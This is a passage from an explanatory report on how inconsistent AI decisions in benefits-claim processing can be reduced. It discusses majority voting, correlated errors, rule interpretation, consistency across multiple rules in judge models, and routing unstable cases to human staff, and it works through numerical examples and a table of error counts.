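| 3 | 78% | 34% |
| 5 | 84% | 27% |
| 11 | 92% | 14% |
| 21 | 97% | 5% |

If the system approves a claim 70% of the time, taking the majority decision from 21 runs cuts the chance of a wrong decision from 30% to under 3% when approval is right, but raises it from 70% to 97% when refusal is right. Voting also does little to make decisions consistent in very close cases. If the system approves a claim 55% of the time, two such claims still get different decisions about 44% of the time after 21 runs each.

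Whether voting improves accuracy depends on how often the system's usual answer is right. In *Rating Roulette*, the majority answer from three runs was more accurate than the average single run, and for two of the models it was more accurate than the best single run.

On difficult questions, a model's most common answer is often wrong. Zhang, Tang and colleagues took the majority answer from 50 runs per question on a hard science test and found that 42% to 60% of these answers were wrong. If all the questions had been equally difficult for the model, at most 0.6% would have been wrong in three of the four sets of runs, and 8.8% in the fourth. The main reason for the higher error rate was that the model tended to give the same wrong answer to many of the questions, so more runs only made that answer more likely to be the majority.

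Adding runs to a vote helps less when the runs share errors, just as adding cases to a sample helps less when the cases are clustered. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that, as the number of runs grows, the variance of the share of correct votes shrinks towards 0 only if the runs' errors are uncorrelated. Otherwise, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, where p is the chance that one run is right and ρ is the correlation between errors.

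*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, calculates the effective number of votes with the same formula used for the effective number of reviews in a clustered sample. At a correlation of 0.3, eight runs are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and adding more runs can't raise that above 3.3. It rejects the natural remedy for this correlation, which is to give each run a different reasoning strategy.

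Longer reasoning may make the problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. More elaborate voting methods did not reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

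Some models report a probability for each possible answer, so a single run can provide part of the benefit of voting. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had models grade chatbot answers and replaced the single score with the average of all possible scores, weighted by probability. With one Llama model, the share of pairs where the scores contradicted a direct comparison fell from 23% to 15%. A benefits agency could similarly approve a claim when the model gives approval a probability above 50%, but, as with voting, the decision will be wrong if the model favours the wrong answer.

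### Clearer rules and decided cases

Copies disagree more when a rule allows several readings. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether lawyers' methods for interpreting statutes can reduce this disagreement. The researchers turned 56 principles that Anthropic had written for Claude into rules and asked five open models whether chatbot answers complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations.

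They then tested twelve instructions for interpreting the rules, giving all five models the same one each time. One was to read a rule narrowly, by its words, another was to read it broadly, by its purpose, and the other ten came from traditional legal maxims. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, the models generally agreed with each other more when given an instruction, although how much each instruction helped varied from rule to rule.

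The choice of reading can also determine who qualifies. On a narrow reading of the walking rule, Beth does not qualify because she eventually walks more than 20 metres, but on a broad reading she does, because the rule exists for people who cannot get around normally. Instructing the system to follow either reading would make its decisions more consistent, so consistency is no reason to prefer one, and the agency needs a legal ruling to choose between them.

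In another experiment, He and colleagues had a small model rewrite five unclear rules. A larger model judged each version while following the 12 methods of interpretation in turn, and the software kept the wording that produced the least disagreement. They measured disagreement as entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

where P(y) is the share of interpreters who give verdict y. D is 0 when all of them agree. On 5,000 new conversations, it fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 for the original rules to less than 0.1 for every revised one. All 12 interpreters were the same model, however, so they may have agreed partly because they shared its blind spots.

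Rewriting can change what a rule requires. One original rule required a model to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new version only forbids promoting or condoning it. An answer that takes no position might break the original rule but not the new one. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a lawyer might disagree. He et al. warn that their method does not guarantee that a revised rule still does what its author intended. An agency also cannot rewrite a statute, only the guidance on how to apply it.

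Adding decided cases to the instructions does not change the rule's text. He and colleagues compare this kind of consistency to *stare decisis*, the principle that courts follow earlier rulings, though they did not test it on AI models. For the walking rule, the agency could add Anna's case, with the panel's reasons, and a contrasting case of someone who walks 60 metres before resting and does not qualify. The contrasting case matters because a system given only successful claims may start approving anyone who mentions a rest. Somebody also has to remove old cases when the law changes.

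### Rules that change each other's effect

A new instruction can unintentionally change decisions under other rules. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether chatbot answers broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. They asked about each rule separately and about the whole list at once. In one example, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this answer broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it considered that rule on its own, but found no violation when it judged the same answer against the full list.

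Breaking one rule means breaking the ruleset, so the two procedures should agree. Liao and colleagues score a verdict of "violated" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "not violated" as 0, and call a model inconsistent on a case if

verdict on the whole list ≠ highest verdict on any single rule

With two rules, models were inconsistent on about 10% to 30% of cases. With all 57, they were inconsistent on 40% to 80%.

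Some of this increase may come from false alarms in the separate checks. If a model wrongly reports a violation in 1% of checks, 57 checks will produce at least one false report for about 44% of harmless answers. But Liao and colleagues compared verdicts rule by rule and found a significant difference for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model. The models were nearly always more lenient when given the full list. The study had no independent set of correct answers, so it cannot show whether models are too lenient with the full list or too strict when checking rules separately.

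Requiring models to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one reduced inconsistency in three models but increased it in two. Retraining worked better. Liao and colleagues trained a Gemma model to make its verdict on the full list of rules match its separate verdicts on each rule, and its inconsistency on new cases fell from 71% to 38%. The retrained model changed 4% of its verdicts on single rules and 36% of its verdicts on the full list. Liao and colleagues say that training the separate verdicts to match the full-list verdict would have been equally valid, so the retraining improved consistency but not necessarily accuracy.

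The other remedy had software rewrite the ruleset and left the model unchanged. The two best versions added explicit priorities and exceptions, so the model no longer had to decide which rule should prevail. They made 18% and 21% of cases newly consistent, and 4% newly inconsistent. An agency that adds the walking ruling to its instructions should therefore retest claims under its other rules and say which rule prevails if two conflict.

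### Sending unstable cases to people

An agency can also let people decide the cases on which the system is unstable. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, choose these cases by combining agreement among models with stability under small changes:

score = |average probability − ½| − average change in probability under small changes

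The first part of the score is large when the models are, on average, clearly in favour or clearly against. The second part measures how much their answers change when the researchers slightly alter the numbers that represent the text inside each model. Cases with low scores go to a person.

Suppose three models give a claim approval probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and small changes to the claim move these by 0.05 on average. The average probability is 0.30 above 0.5, so the score is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. A second claim gets 0.70, 0.50 and 0.45, and small changes move these by 0.10. Its average is only 0.05 above 0.5, so its score is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. With a threshold of 0.2, the system decides the first claim and a person decides the second.

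Banerjee and colleagues trained 100 versions of a model that differed only in the random choices made during training and were almost equally accurate. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same, using a single model's score to choose cases for human review missed about 40% of the errors. Using three models missed about 25%, and using all 100 missed about 15%. Most of the improvement came from the first ten models. They stress that models can agree and still be wrong, as the remaining errors show.

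The method can create a lot of work. Banerjee and colleagues let the share of cases sent to people exceed the models' error rate by up to 15 percentage points. An agency with a 5% error rate could therefore send people up to 200,000 of its 1,000,000 claims, enough work for about 60 full-time jobs. An agency that rents one model also cannot train 100 versions of it, but it can roughly approximate them by rerunning each file with and without immaterial changes.

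Using the model's own confidence, rather than instability between runs, to choose which cases go to officials requires care. Althoubi found that the probability a model gave its answer could predict right answers with reasoning turned off and wrong ones with it turned on. If the unstable cases go to many officials, differences between officials will replace some of the differences between runs. Sending similar cases to the same small team reduces this, and the team's rulings can go into the instructions.

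### When a wrong decision becomes uniform

The main objection to all these methods is that they can make a wrong decision uniform. To gauge the extent of this problem, suppose the system always decides 888,000 of the agency's 1,000,000 claims correctly. It is right 70% of the time on another 80,000 claims, right 30% of the time on 20,000, and always wrong on the remaining 12,000. The table shows the number of wrong decisions in each group.

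| Method | Disagreement rate | Usually right (80,000) | Usually wrong (20,000) | Always wrong (12,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 4.2% | 24,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 | 50,000 |
| Majority of 5 runs | 2.7% | 13,000 | 16,700 | 12,000 | 41,800 |
| Majority of 21 runs | 0.5% | 2,100 | 19,500 | 12,000 | 33,600 |
| 5 runs, with conflicts decided by people | 0.6% | 200 | 3,400 | 12,000 | 15,600 |

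A vote of 21 removes nearly 90% of the disagreement but only a third of the errors. It helps about 21,900 people in the group whose claims the system usually gets right, harms about 5,500 in the group whose claims it usually gets wrong, and makes no difference to the 12,000 whose claims it always gets wrong. The objection therefore shows that the fall in disagreement greatly overstates the improvement, but not that voting is harmful overall.

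Voting also hides disagreement between runs that could prompt someone to review a claim. Two single runs on a claim in the usually-wrong group differ 42% of the time, but two final decisions, each from a vote of 21 runs, differ only 5% of the time. The agency should keep the vote counts and treat a result such as 13 to 8 as a reason to read the file.

The last row of the table shows the advantage of sending conflicts to people, assuming they decide correctly. Disagreement is about as low as with 21 runs, and fewer than half as many errors remain. But people have to decide roughly 83,000 claims, which would take 25 full-time staff.

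Asking several different models can't replace this, because they make too many of the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested voting and concluded that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding their answers in sources, not from consensus.

Changes to rules and instructions carry the same risk, because a mistaken ruling added to the instructions reaches every copy at once. The agency should test such changes on cases that people have decided independently, and count both the conflicts that disappear and the right decisions that become wrong. Otherwise a change can look like an improvement without helping anyone, as when VA removed a requirement from its manual but the letters to survivors stayed the same.

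To find the errors that every run repeats, the agency still has to check some unanimous decisions against the rules. In the example, a random sample of 10,000 unanimous decisions would contain about 170 errors, about 130 of them from the 12,000 claims that the system always gets wrong. If several errors involve the same rule, the agency can start a new look-back.
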